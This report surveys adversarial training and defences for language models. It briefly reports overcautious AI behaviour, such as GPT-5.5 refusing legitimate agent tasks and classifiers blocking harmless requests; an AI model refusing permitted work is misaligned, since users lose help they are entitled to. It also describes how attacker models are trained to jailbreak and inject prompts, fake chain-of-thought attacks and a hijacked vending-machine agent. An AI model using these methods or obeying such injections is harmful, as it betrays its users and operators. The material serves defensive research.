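Some outside commentators thought Anthropic was right about the Amazon finding but were wary of its role in setting the rules. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the jailbreak was minor at most, though it admits to knowing very little about the details. It also portrays the company as trying to write rules that the whole industry may have to follow. Anthropic developed its scale straight after a dispute in which its best argument was that the jailbreak added no new capability, and capability gain is the only axis that can reduce the result to zero by itself. The rule is still sensible, but it gives a lot of influence to whoever decides which models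 and tools to compare with.

At present, the developer usually judges how severe a jailbreak is. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that AI companies listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for improving safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave has seen this from the researchers' side as head of FAR.AI, and found that even an organisation with good contacts was treated inconsistently.

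A shared scale would make these arguments easier to follow, because a researcher who disagreed with a rating could say which of the four scores was wrong. But it might not have prevented the June dispute. The government and Anthropic could have agreed on every axis and still disagreed about the capability gain, because Anthropic did not publish its full comparison with other models until the day the government lifted the controls.

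## Can attacks written by a model make its own family safer?

Training on attacks written by a model can make its own family safer, at least against similar attacks. The protection doesn't reliably extend to attackers that weren't used in the training. OpenAI built an attacker model called GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, which now resists nearly all of them. But when university researchers trained a much smaller attacker against two of the GPT-5.6 models, it succeeded within ten tries in 94% of test cases on one and 45% on the other.

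In adversarial training, developers collect attacks that work and reward the model for resisting them. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-Red* that the usual sources (human red-teamers, prompted models and real misuse) supply too few attacks. A model learns to resist the particular patterns it has seen but stays vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. An attacker model that keeps learning could supply far more variety, but training one is difficult.

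### Why an attacker has so little to learn from

Researchers often train attackers by reinforcement learning. The attacker writes a batch of prompts, a judge scores the target's replies, and training makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like the ones that scored well. Training runs into the sparse-reward problem if the target refuses everything, because every prompt then scores zero and the scores don't distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts.

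Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, put it mathematically. If a batch contains K prompts and each succeeds with probability s, the chance that the batch includes both a success and a failure is

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

If a batch has 64 prompts and each has a 1% chance of success, the attacker learns something from about 47% of batches. If the chance is one in 10,000, it learns something from fewer than 1% of them.

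The attacker may also refuse. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.5-9B as their attacker. When they trained it directly against a guarded target, it often declined to write any prompts and learned nothing. A little fine-tuning removed those refusals, but the attacker still mostly failed because the target kept refusing.

### Practising on weakened targets

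One solution is to train the attacker on an easier version of the target. Li et al. (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained "investigator" models to write prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour in a target, such as complying with harmful requests or making things up. Later in 2025, the research organisation Transluce trained investigators on 48 requests for dangerous instructions, mostly about weapons and drugs.

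As Burzyński and colleagues describe it, Transluce's method sends the investigator's prompt to a modified version of the target that gives harmful answers more readily. It then corrects the score for how likely the original target would be to give the same answer. In outline,

reward = judge's score + log(chance of the answer from the original / chance from the modified version)

Suppose the original model is a million times less likely than the modified version to give a harmful answer after one prompt, but only a thousand times less likely after another. Both prompts would almost certainly fail on the original, but the second gets a higher reward, which gives the attacker a signal that it's closer to working.

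Burzyński and colleagues tried a simpler approach. They trained a set of changes to the target's weights that removes most of its refusals, then applied a varying share α of those changes:

weights = original weights + α × refusal-removing changes

The attacker starts at α = 1, where the target refuses very little. Each time a batch of prompts averages 60 out of 100, α falls by 0.2, until it reaches 0 and the attacker is working against the original target. The partly weakened copies answer some prompts and refuse others, which gives the attacker something to learn from. The steps have to be fairly small. When α went straight from 0.5 to 0, all three attackers failed on the original.

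For the main test, Burzyński and colleagues chose requests on which thousands of prompts from an untrained attacker had failed. They trained separate attackers for 12 combinations of request and target. The gradual curriculum had the highest average single-try success rate in all 12, ranging from under 1% to 61%. Direct training and Transluce's reward each had appreciable success on only one combination.

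Transluce's reward did better when a single attacker trained on eight requests at once. On 39 unseen requests, this attacker succeeded 60% of the time against Gemma 4 31B and 63% against gpt-oss-120b, compared with 44% and 54% for the gradual curriculum. Direct training reached only 7% on Gemma but 56% on gpt-oss-120b, perhaps because the easier requests prepared the attacker for the harder ones. These rates are uncertain because judge models agreed on only 78–90% of verdicts and gpt-oss-120b judged its own answers.

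Both methods need access to the target's internals, which a closed model's developer has but outsiders don't. They can also be cheap, with training runs costing about $50 to $200 each. But Burzyński and colleagues didn't test whether training on the jailbreaks they found made the targets safer.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI has gone further and trained its production models on the attacks. Earlier, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) described a way to train attackers that write prompt injections, and OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reported using reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in its browser agent. GPT-Red, which the company announced in July 2026, is a much larger effort. Training it took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning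 stage for recent GPT-5 models.

GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which the attacker trains at the same time as a varied group of target models, called defenders. Each round goes like this:

1. The software picks a task, a defender and a malicious goal, such as leaking private data.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, for example in an email that the defender will read.
3. GPT-Red tries drafts on the defender, reads the results and submits a final attack.
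4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and GPT-Red earns nothing for those.
5. The defender carries out its task with the final attack in place.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes the user's task.
7. Training updates both models.

The defender has to finish its task because it could otherwise resist every attack by doing nothing. Self-play also helps with sparse rewards, since the defenders become harder to attack as GPT-Red improves. Wallace and colleagues also ran smaller self-play experiments with a different attacker, which started from an internal model trained only to be helpful. When the defender learned to resist one type of attack, the attacker's success rate dipped, and the attacker then switched to another type.

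GPT-Red controls only what a real attacker plausibly could:

| Scenario | What GPT-Red can change |
|---|---|
| Web search and research | The text of one website |
| Connected email or calendar | One item, such as the body of an email |
| Other tools | One tool's output, where it contains outside material |
| Coding | Selected local files or one tool's output |
| Using a computer through screenshots | Part of a page, such as an advert or a comment |
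| Reading documents and images | One image, which must leave the user's task solvable |
| Chat governed by an operator's rules | One message that ranks below those rules |
| Requests that the defender should refuse | The user's messages, over one or more turns |

The attacker can't edit privileged files, such as the one that holds the user's instructions to the agent. For requests the defender should refuse, the judge scores how close the answer comes to a maximally harmful one. The rules exclude attacks that already contain the forbidden content and merely ask the defender to translate or reword it. Such attacks have inflated success rates in other studies.

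The number of defenders mattered, because early versions of the attacker that trained against only one tended to settle on a narrow type of attack. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that succeeded on one didn't always work on the others, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that the company keeps the attacker separate from its deployed models so that the public can't use the malicious skills GPT-Red learned in training. The deployed models learn only from GPT-Red's attacks. This precaution is sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the results. Yin and colleagues note that OpenAI hasn't released the model or its training details.

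### How good an attacker is it?

OpenAI first compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers at attacking GPT-5.1, using scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition that were different from GPT-Red's training scenarios. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans.

Part of this lead comes from testing drafts on the target. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and considerably better when it could query the target. GPT-Red still beat GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries, so its training evidently helped too. The scenarios were new to GPT-Red, but it may have trained against GPT-5.1, since its training targets included past OpenAI models. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't try.

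GPT-Red then attacked a live agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent, made by the company Andon Labs, talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on, and it achieved all three of its goals:

- cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50
- order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50
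- cancel another customer's order

The attack on the live system used fake metadata to make the message appear to come from a trusted administrator. Mao and colleagues had found the same weakness in most of the agents they tested. GPT-Red succeeded against a real agent after practising only on an imitation, though the test covered just one vending machine. OpenAI says it disclosed the vulnerabilities and that new safeguards are being tested.

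In a third test, GPT-Red tried to get a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini to leak data in ten scenarios. GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy scenarios but stalled on the harder ones, while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks.

All of these results involve OpenAI models attacking other OpenAI models or, in the vending machine's case, a model that OpenAI doesn't name. They don't show that GPT-Red benefits from being related to its targets, because OpenAI didn't train an equally capable attacker from another family for comparison. GPT-Red discovered a "fake chain-of-thought" attack, in which the injected text imitates the target's own reasoning, so the target treats it as something it has already thought. This attack doesn't seem to depend on a family relationship, since Wallace and colleagues report that it works on a wide range of models, and other researchers discovered it independently.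 An attacker from the same family might still be better at the imitation.

### What the training did for GPT-5.6

After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to write prompt injections for GPT-5.6's training. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had done the same for previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. Fake chain-of-thought attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but succeed less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which a user types into the chat, succeed on Sol.

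Indirect injections, hidden in material that an agent reads, succeed more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for the cheaper Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the cheapest.

The 84% and the newer figures of under 4% can't be compared directly. The 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found at least one working attack. The newer figures are the number of successful attacks divided by the total number of queries to the target, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). If GPT-Red needed 100 queries to find one working attack, the rate would be 1%, even though a real attacker would have succeeded. On the other hand, OpenAI ran its indirect-injection exercise without the additional protections that surround a deployed model, so the rates may overstate the danger to users.

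A better test of robustness is whether GPT-5.6 resists attacks that differ from its training examples. OpenAI trained it on the weaker half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. The company also excluded whole datasets and all attacks on coding agents from the training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these held-out attacks, depending on the test. That is a big improvement on earlier models and suggests the model didn't just memorise particular attacks, but a substantial share still worked.

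OpenAI says the training didn't reduce the model's ordinary abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests. An independent check would be useful because GPT-5.5, whose training had already included attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, was overcautious in the AgentBoundary tests. But those attacks may not have contributed to its caution.

### What happens with a different attacker

Yin and colleagues ran the most direct outside test of GPT-5.6. They trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, to write injections for GitHub tasks, then tested it on GitHub, shopping and everyday tasks. When they trained it directly against Luna or Terra, its injections never succeeded and it learned nothing.

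The researchers couldn't weaken a closed model's safeguards, so they had the attacker practice on less robust models from the same family. It trained first on GPT-5-nano, then on Luna and finally on Terra. Starting with the older GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano cut the attacker's success rate against Luna from 87.5% to 1.4%, because almost none of what it learned on GPT-4o-mini worked on Luna. Skipping Luna cut its success rate against Terra from 45.0% to 1.6%.

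| Target | GPT-Red's indirect attacks, average per query | Yin and colleagues' attacker, one try | Yin and colleagues' attacker, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 18.3% | 45.0% |

The two studies used different tasks and probably different reasoning settings, so the size of the gap between their results isn't very meaningful. The change in ranking is more informative. Luna resisted GPT-Red slightly better than Terra did but was far more vulnerable to the other attacker, so a model's score against GPT-Red doesn't seem to predict how well it will resist a different attacker.

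The most likely explanation is that a different side trained last in each case. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from a finished version of GPT-Red, whereas Yin and colleagues trained their attacker against finished versions of Luna and Terra. Real attackers are in the same position as Yin and colleagues' attacker, since they can keep working on a model after its release. To make its test fairer, OpenAI could train GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 and then measure how often it succeeds.

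The small attacker also worked against models other than GPT-5.6. Without further training, it succeeded within ten tries in 47.3% of cases on the newer GPT-6-Luna and 35.5% on Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. Further training against Muse Spark raised its success rate on that model to 82.3%. But Yin and colleagues' curriculum stopped at Terra, so their highest success rates shouldn't be taken as estimates for Sol.

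*On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested Sol and several competitors. It compared injections that have a fixed goal with "near-target" injections, which aim for an incorrect outcome close to what the user asked for. The table gives success rates on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks.

| Model | Fixed goal, one try | Near-target, one try | Near-target, three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 13.7% | 32.4% |
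| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 6.2% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 5.4% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 7.5% |

All four models look almost immune to attacks with fixed goals, but Sol is the weakest of the four against near-target goals. This could be a side effect of what GPT-Red trains for, since goals such as leaking data or deleting files are quite unlike the user's task, and a model can learn to notice that. An instruction that slightly changes the task is harder to recognise as an attack, but it's also usually less damaging. Sol failed only 2.1% of the time on one try when the near-target outcome was harmful and not just wrong.

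Other tests show that a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is, by itself, weak evidence that a model is safe. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), existing injections succeeded on 0.49% of tasks with GPT-5.5, but an attacker that could revise them up to 64 times succeeded on 65%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the rate rose from 2% to 31%. Attacks that had to change something in an application, not just alter the answer, succeeded less often, at 29% for GPT-5.5 and 8% for Sonnet 5. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) concludes that even the most robust models remain vulnerable to groups of agents that share notes while they search for attacks.

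Adversarial training can still make an adaptive attack much harder. *SecPO* (2026) tested three versions of Qwen3.6-27B against an attacker allowed up to 800 tries per case. The attacker succeeded on 81.3% of cases with the undefended model, 78.8% with a version hardened by the earlier Meta-SecAlign method and 8.8% with a version trained by the new method. Each success against the new method cost $34.90 on average, about six times as much as against Meta-SecAlign. Meta-SecAlign had also done poorly against *Claudini*'s attack algorithms, so the choice of training method evidently matters at least as much as the decision to train on attacks. The SecPO result comes from the method's own paper, and an attacker designed specifically to defeat the method might do better.

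### Jailbreaks have improved less than injections

GPT-Red mostly made GPT-5.6 better at resisting prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks for harmful content, multi-turn attacks and image-based attacks. The system card's results fit that. Sol resisted difficult multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 when OpenAI tested it without the outside safeguards. Resistance to known injections in search and other tool results rose from 42% for GPT-5.1 to 70% for GPT-5.4 and 91% for Sol.

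OpenAI has also run an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours, and it protects the model with classifiers. Outside tests have had mixed results. According to the security vendor Penligent, the system card says that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the attacks the institute reported.

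After launch, however, Sol withstood FAR.AI's tests, which looked for jailbreaks that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that finding one for Sol with FAR.AI's tools would cost more than $14,000. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because FAR.AI used an automated toolkit that recombines known techniques, and it says that a skilled attacker could probably find many more jailbreaks. OpenAI's fixes before launch may also have made Sol harder to jailbreak.

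Other developers also train on attacks. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of adversarial training by reinforcement learning, and Burzyński and colleagues cite Google's Gemini 2.5 report for its use of automated red-teaming. Claude Opus 5 resisted near-target injections better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Sonnet 5 resisted adaptive browser attacks better than GPT-5.5. These results make it hard to argue that GPT-Red has put OpenAI ahead, but the models differ in too many other ways for the comparisons to show which company's adversarial training works best.

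## What limits the damage when an attack succeeds?

The most reliable way to limit the damage is to restrict what an agent can do, because the restrictions still apply after an attack succeeds. Developers can also act earlier by training models not to write attacks and by putting safety classifiers between the user and the model. All of these defences stop some attacks and hinder some legitimate work.

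### Refusing to write attacks

A model that refused to act as the attacker would block the indirect route that Kritz and colleagues used. Some models already refuse part of the time, but there seems to be no published test of training models specifically to refuse this role. Such training would do little to stop someone who can switch to a more cooperative model.

The main drawback is that safeguards can also block authorised red-teamers, who make the same requests as attackers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 shows how hard it is to help one group and refuse the other. In tests without the released product's surrounding safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests the least often.

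Under verified access, the developer checks who a user is before giving them a model with fewer safeguards. The wording of a request can't show who the user is. The GTG-1002 operators, for example, only had to tell Claude that they worked for security firms. By November 2026, organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2, the less guarded version of Fable 5.2, through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

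Business customers outside the cybersecurity programme can also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks the fixes, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This gives them some of the model's ability but doesn't let them ask it for anything they like.

Verification can't stop a vetted user from misusing the model, or a thief from using a vetted user's account. It also favours established organisations over independent researchers, who find many jailbreaks. The existing programmes are for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic lists "red teaming" among the activities it expects to block in Fable 5 until it can better limit access to "known good actors", but the term probably refers to attacks on computer systems, since it appears next to penetration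 testing. Anthropic's lists don't include writing jailbreaks for language models.

### Classifiers and the safety margin

An attacker who has jailbroken the model itself still has to get past the safety classifiers, which screen both requests and answers.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
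| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block it for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but still block a large share |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, debugging, analysing logs | Allow it |

The two middle categories are the difficult ones. Criminals and penetration testers both write exploits, and a classifier can't determine from the text who the writer is or whose permission they have. The rule about flaws is also hard to apply, because the answer depends on the code and on what competing models can do that month.

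Since classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the "safety margin", and a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid it. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and compare two invented settings:

| Setting | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin (catches 90% of harmful requests, blocks 1% of harmless ones) | 10 | 999 |
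| Wide margin (catches 99% of harmful requests, blocks 5% of harmless ones) | 1 | 4,995 |

The wide margin catches nine more harmful requests and blocks almost 4,000 more harmless ones. The second number is so much larger because harmless requests are far more common. The wide margin may still be worth using if one of those nine requests could lead to a serious attack.

The margin also limits the damage from weak jailbreaks, because a request that gets only slightly past the boundary probably gives the attacker something harmless. Anthropic classified all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 as weak in this sense, including the one that led to the model's suspension.

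At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). They interfere much more in some fields. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56% when the testers counted its refusals as failures. Safeguards can also hinder safety research, because outsiders can't easily measure what a model can do if its classifiers block the test.

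Anthropic has since reduced these downsides. It narrowed the margin for biology, and since Fable 5.1 it has let all users search source code for vulnerabilities. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and the company claims the safeguards are just as robust, according to Help Net Security. If that's right, better classifiers can avoid much of the downside. However, Opus 5.5 launched with a temporarily wider margin.

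Classifiers miss attacks whose individual requests don't look dangerous. GTG-1002, for example, divided its campaign into small technical jobs. Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse, which can catch some of these attacks, but only once they have begun. The cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud or scams that involve no malware, although separate classifiers handle some of those. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that an automated search had got past leading classifiers.

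### How often injections still get through

A prompt injection may direct the model to take an action that no misuse classifier would flag, such as forwarding an email. Developers have safeguards against injection, but the damage still depends heavily on whether the model follows the hidden instruction. They now often measure this and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

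The card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, includes a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results but not whether extra safeguards were on. For two earlier Claude models, VentureBeat gives results with safeguards on and off:

| Model | Test | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
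|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | Not given | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Not given | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Not given | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | Off | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | On | 2.09% |
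| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer | 200 | On | 57.1% |

Opus 5 was the most robust model on the Gray Swan benchmark. The comparison comes from Anthropic's own card, so it would be good for another developer or an independent tester to repeat it. The rise from 0.2% to 2.0% is roughly what you'd expect from more tries alone, since fifteen independent attempts with a 0.2% chance each would succeed at least once about 3% of the time.

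Whether an attack succeeds depends as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. When it operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. Safeguards lowered the success rate, but an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded more than half the time.

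Opus 5 did much better in a web browser, where no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports. This doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent would meet, a true rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes in 129 about one time in 20. Real attackers also look for whatever works instead of choosing attacks at random, and the revised attacks in *BrowseSafe++* succeeded far more often than the originals.

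Anthropic reports that, without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in its card. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, so operators should assume that an injection will sometimes work.

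### Restricting what the agent can do

One option is to help the agent judge its actions better. Yang and colleagues trained a small add-on that revises an agent's reasoning just before it acts, using what the agent has learned about permissions during the task. Across ten set-ups, agents' completion rate on authorised tasks that look risky rose by 18.2 percentage points, and their safety on unauthorised tasks rose by 5.4 points. So some of the overcaution in the *AgentBoundary* results is avoidable. But the add-on is also a model, so an attacker might fool it too.

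Ordinary software can enforce limits that don't depend on any model's judgement. The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. For example, the shop could restrict its support agent to opening the signed-in customer's orders and refunding each order once, for no more than the customer paid. An attacker with one order could then get at most one refund, even after 10,000 messages, though they might still get a refund they aren't owed.

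*Progent* (2025) applies least privilege to every tool call, checking the details of the call as well as the name of the tool. On AgentDojo, it cut the success rate of injections from 39.9% to 1.0% and left the agent about as useful as before. A defence that allowed or blocked whole tools stopped fewer attacks and left the agent less useful. Most of the attacks that survived *Progent* used calls very similar to the ones the task needed, and according to the paper, even a person probably couldn't have picked them out.

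Strict rules can block legitimate work when that work is unpredictable. In a small test of *aiAuthZ* (2026), which checks an agent's calls against a list of permitted actions, the agent's success on ordinary banking tasks fell from 100% to 80% because the rules blocked a genuine first payment to a new recipient. The two models in the test had resisted every attack without the rules, so the rules had no measured benefit. However, they blocked seven tool calls that would have helped the attacker, which suggests that they would be useful if the model's own resistance failed.

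These limits work only if they are in place and correctly set, which they weren't in the tests that Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes. Permissions can also be broader than they look. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) notes that permission to connect to a website covers everything the agent might do there, not only what the operator had in mind. Anthropic's documentation warns customers not to treat the model's behaviour as a security control.

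### Keeping commands apart from untrusted text

A design called CaMeL separates the user's commands from the untrusted material that an agent reads:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and other trusted information. It writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent may call and when.
2. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material, for example to summarise a web page, but it has no tools.
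3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of which values came from untrusted sources.

The planning model never sees the web page, so an instruction hidden there can't add a step to the plan.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that this protection can fail when several agents work together. The researchers protected three agents separately and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants to send the applicants' details to an outside address. They then asked the agents to summarise the details and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The coordinating agent put the summary into its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as a request from its user and emailed the details to the outside address.

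To fix this, Peters-Gill and colleagues had the agents pass commands and data through separate channels. The software rejects any command that depends on a tool's output. They call the result multi-CaMeL and tested it on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attack cases per model:

| Model | No CaMeL | Each agent protected separately | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
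| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

On a separate set of 112 multi-step professional tasks, protecting each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the separate channels reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Tasks fail partly because the planning model has to write its program before it has seen any of the data. Stronger models are better at this, so the losses may keep shrinking.

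GPT-5.5's zero in the table probably reflects easy attacks, as Peters-Gill and colleagues caution, so it doesn't show that the model can do without the protection. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.5 within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time. The case for multi-CaMeL rests more on its design than on these scores. If the software works as intended, even a new and very persuasive injection can't add a tool call to the plan.

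Despite that guarantee, an injection can still influence which of the planned steps the agent takes, or make the quarantined model write a false summary. This leaves room for near-target attacks, which aim for a wrong result close to what the user wanted and worked best against GPT-5.6 Sol. CaMeL can also enforce rules about where private data may go, but Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it without any such rules. The planning model trusts the user, so the design does nothing to stop a user from jailbreaking that model.

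### Asking a person first

A person who reviews an agent's actions before they run can catch one that the rules allow but that is obviously wrong in context. Payments and deletions are good candidates for this approval because they are hard to undo. But people stop reading the requests when they keep coming. Exame reports that Anthropic acknowledges this fatigue and offers isolation as a partial remedy. An agent that can work freely inside a fixed boundary needs to ask for approval less often.

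An attacker can exploit the fatigue of the person approving actions by making the agent ask for approval again and again. As with repeated jailbreak attempts, the chance of at least one success grows with the number of tries. If the person wrongly approves a harmful action 2% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 87% after 100 requests, but about 6% if the software allows only three requests per task. In practice the person would probably make more mistakes as they got tired, which makes the cap more useful.

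*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, 2026) compared these defences on 13 tasks with 12 tools. In simulations of a persistent attacker, every combination of defences that relied on prompts or detection models eventually failed, while a rule-based monitor tied to the agent's task stopped all the severe actions. The remaining harm averaged 0.69 on a ten-point scale, and fell to about 0.26 when a person also reviewed the actions that depended on untrusted text. Without such a monitor, human approval failed against repeated requests unless the software limited their number.

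The simulations assumed that defences wear down at a particular rate under repeated attack, which partly explains why the other defences failed completely. The recommendation still seems right: fixed rules should handle most actions, and people should see only the few that are both consequential and open to an outsider's influence. Safety reminders in the system prompt can also help, but they depend on the model's judgement.

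### Should researchers publish their attackers?

Scale AI kept private the conversation that persuades a model to become a red-teamer, and OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company. Both decisions limit the damage by making the attacks harder to obtain. Anthropic's severity scale includes discoverability for the same reason.

Scale AI has a good case for withholding its conversation. It worked on most of the other models that Kritz and colleagues tried, so publishing it would have given everyone a widely usable first step. A developer can retrain its own hosted model, but it can't fix the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. OpenAI's case for withholding GPT-Red rests more on cost, because few attackers could afford to train something like it and releasing it would save them the expense.

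Secrecy may protect less than this suggests. Yin and colleagues' small attacker and Hagendorff and colleagues' written instructions both worked well, so capable attackers can probably build their own tools. Withholding tools mainly stops people with little skill, which still helps because there are more of them.

The case for openness is that outsiders have repeatedly found serious problems in published results. Chouldechova and colleagues found an unfair comparison between two attacks, and Nguyen and colleagues reran published attacks and showed how much a lenient judge can inflate their success rates. Nobody outside Scale AI or OpenAI can check the persuasion step or GPT-Red as thoroughly. Other developers also can't test their own models against an attack they can't obtain.

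Security researchers have long published software flaws responsibly, usually after a fix exists. Anthropic endorses this practice for software because it believes defenders gain more than attackers from knowing what to fix. The argument is weaker for jailbreaks, because a software flaw can usually be fixed, while a jailbreak may exploit a weakness that many models share and nobody knows how to remove.

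Private reporting helps developers fix problems, but it doesn't let other researchers check a published success rate. Anthropic accepts reports of Fable 5 jailbreaks through the bug-reporting service HackerOne, and it has promised to tell the US government about significant ones and share the new safeguards for independent testing.

Verified access could also help. Scale AI could show its conversation to vetted researchers, and OpenAI could keep GPT-Red private but run it on test cases that outsiders choose and publish every result. Both companies could also release complete records of attempts and verdicts with the dangerous text removed. Keeping working attack prompts private is reasonable, at least until developers have had time to respond, but readers should still have a way to check the success rates.
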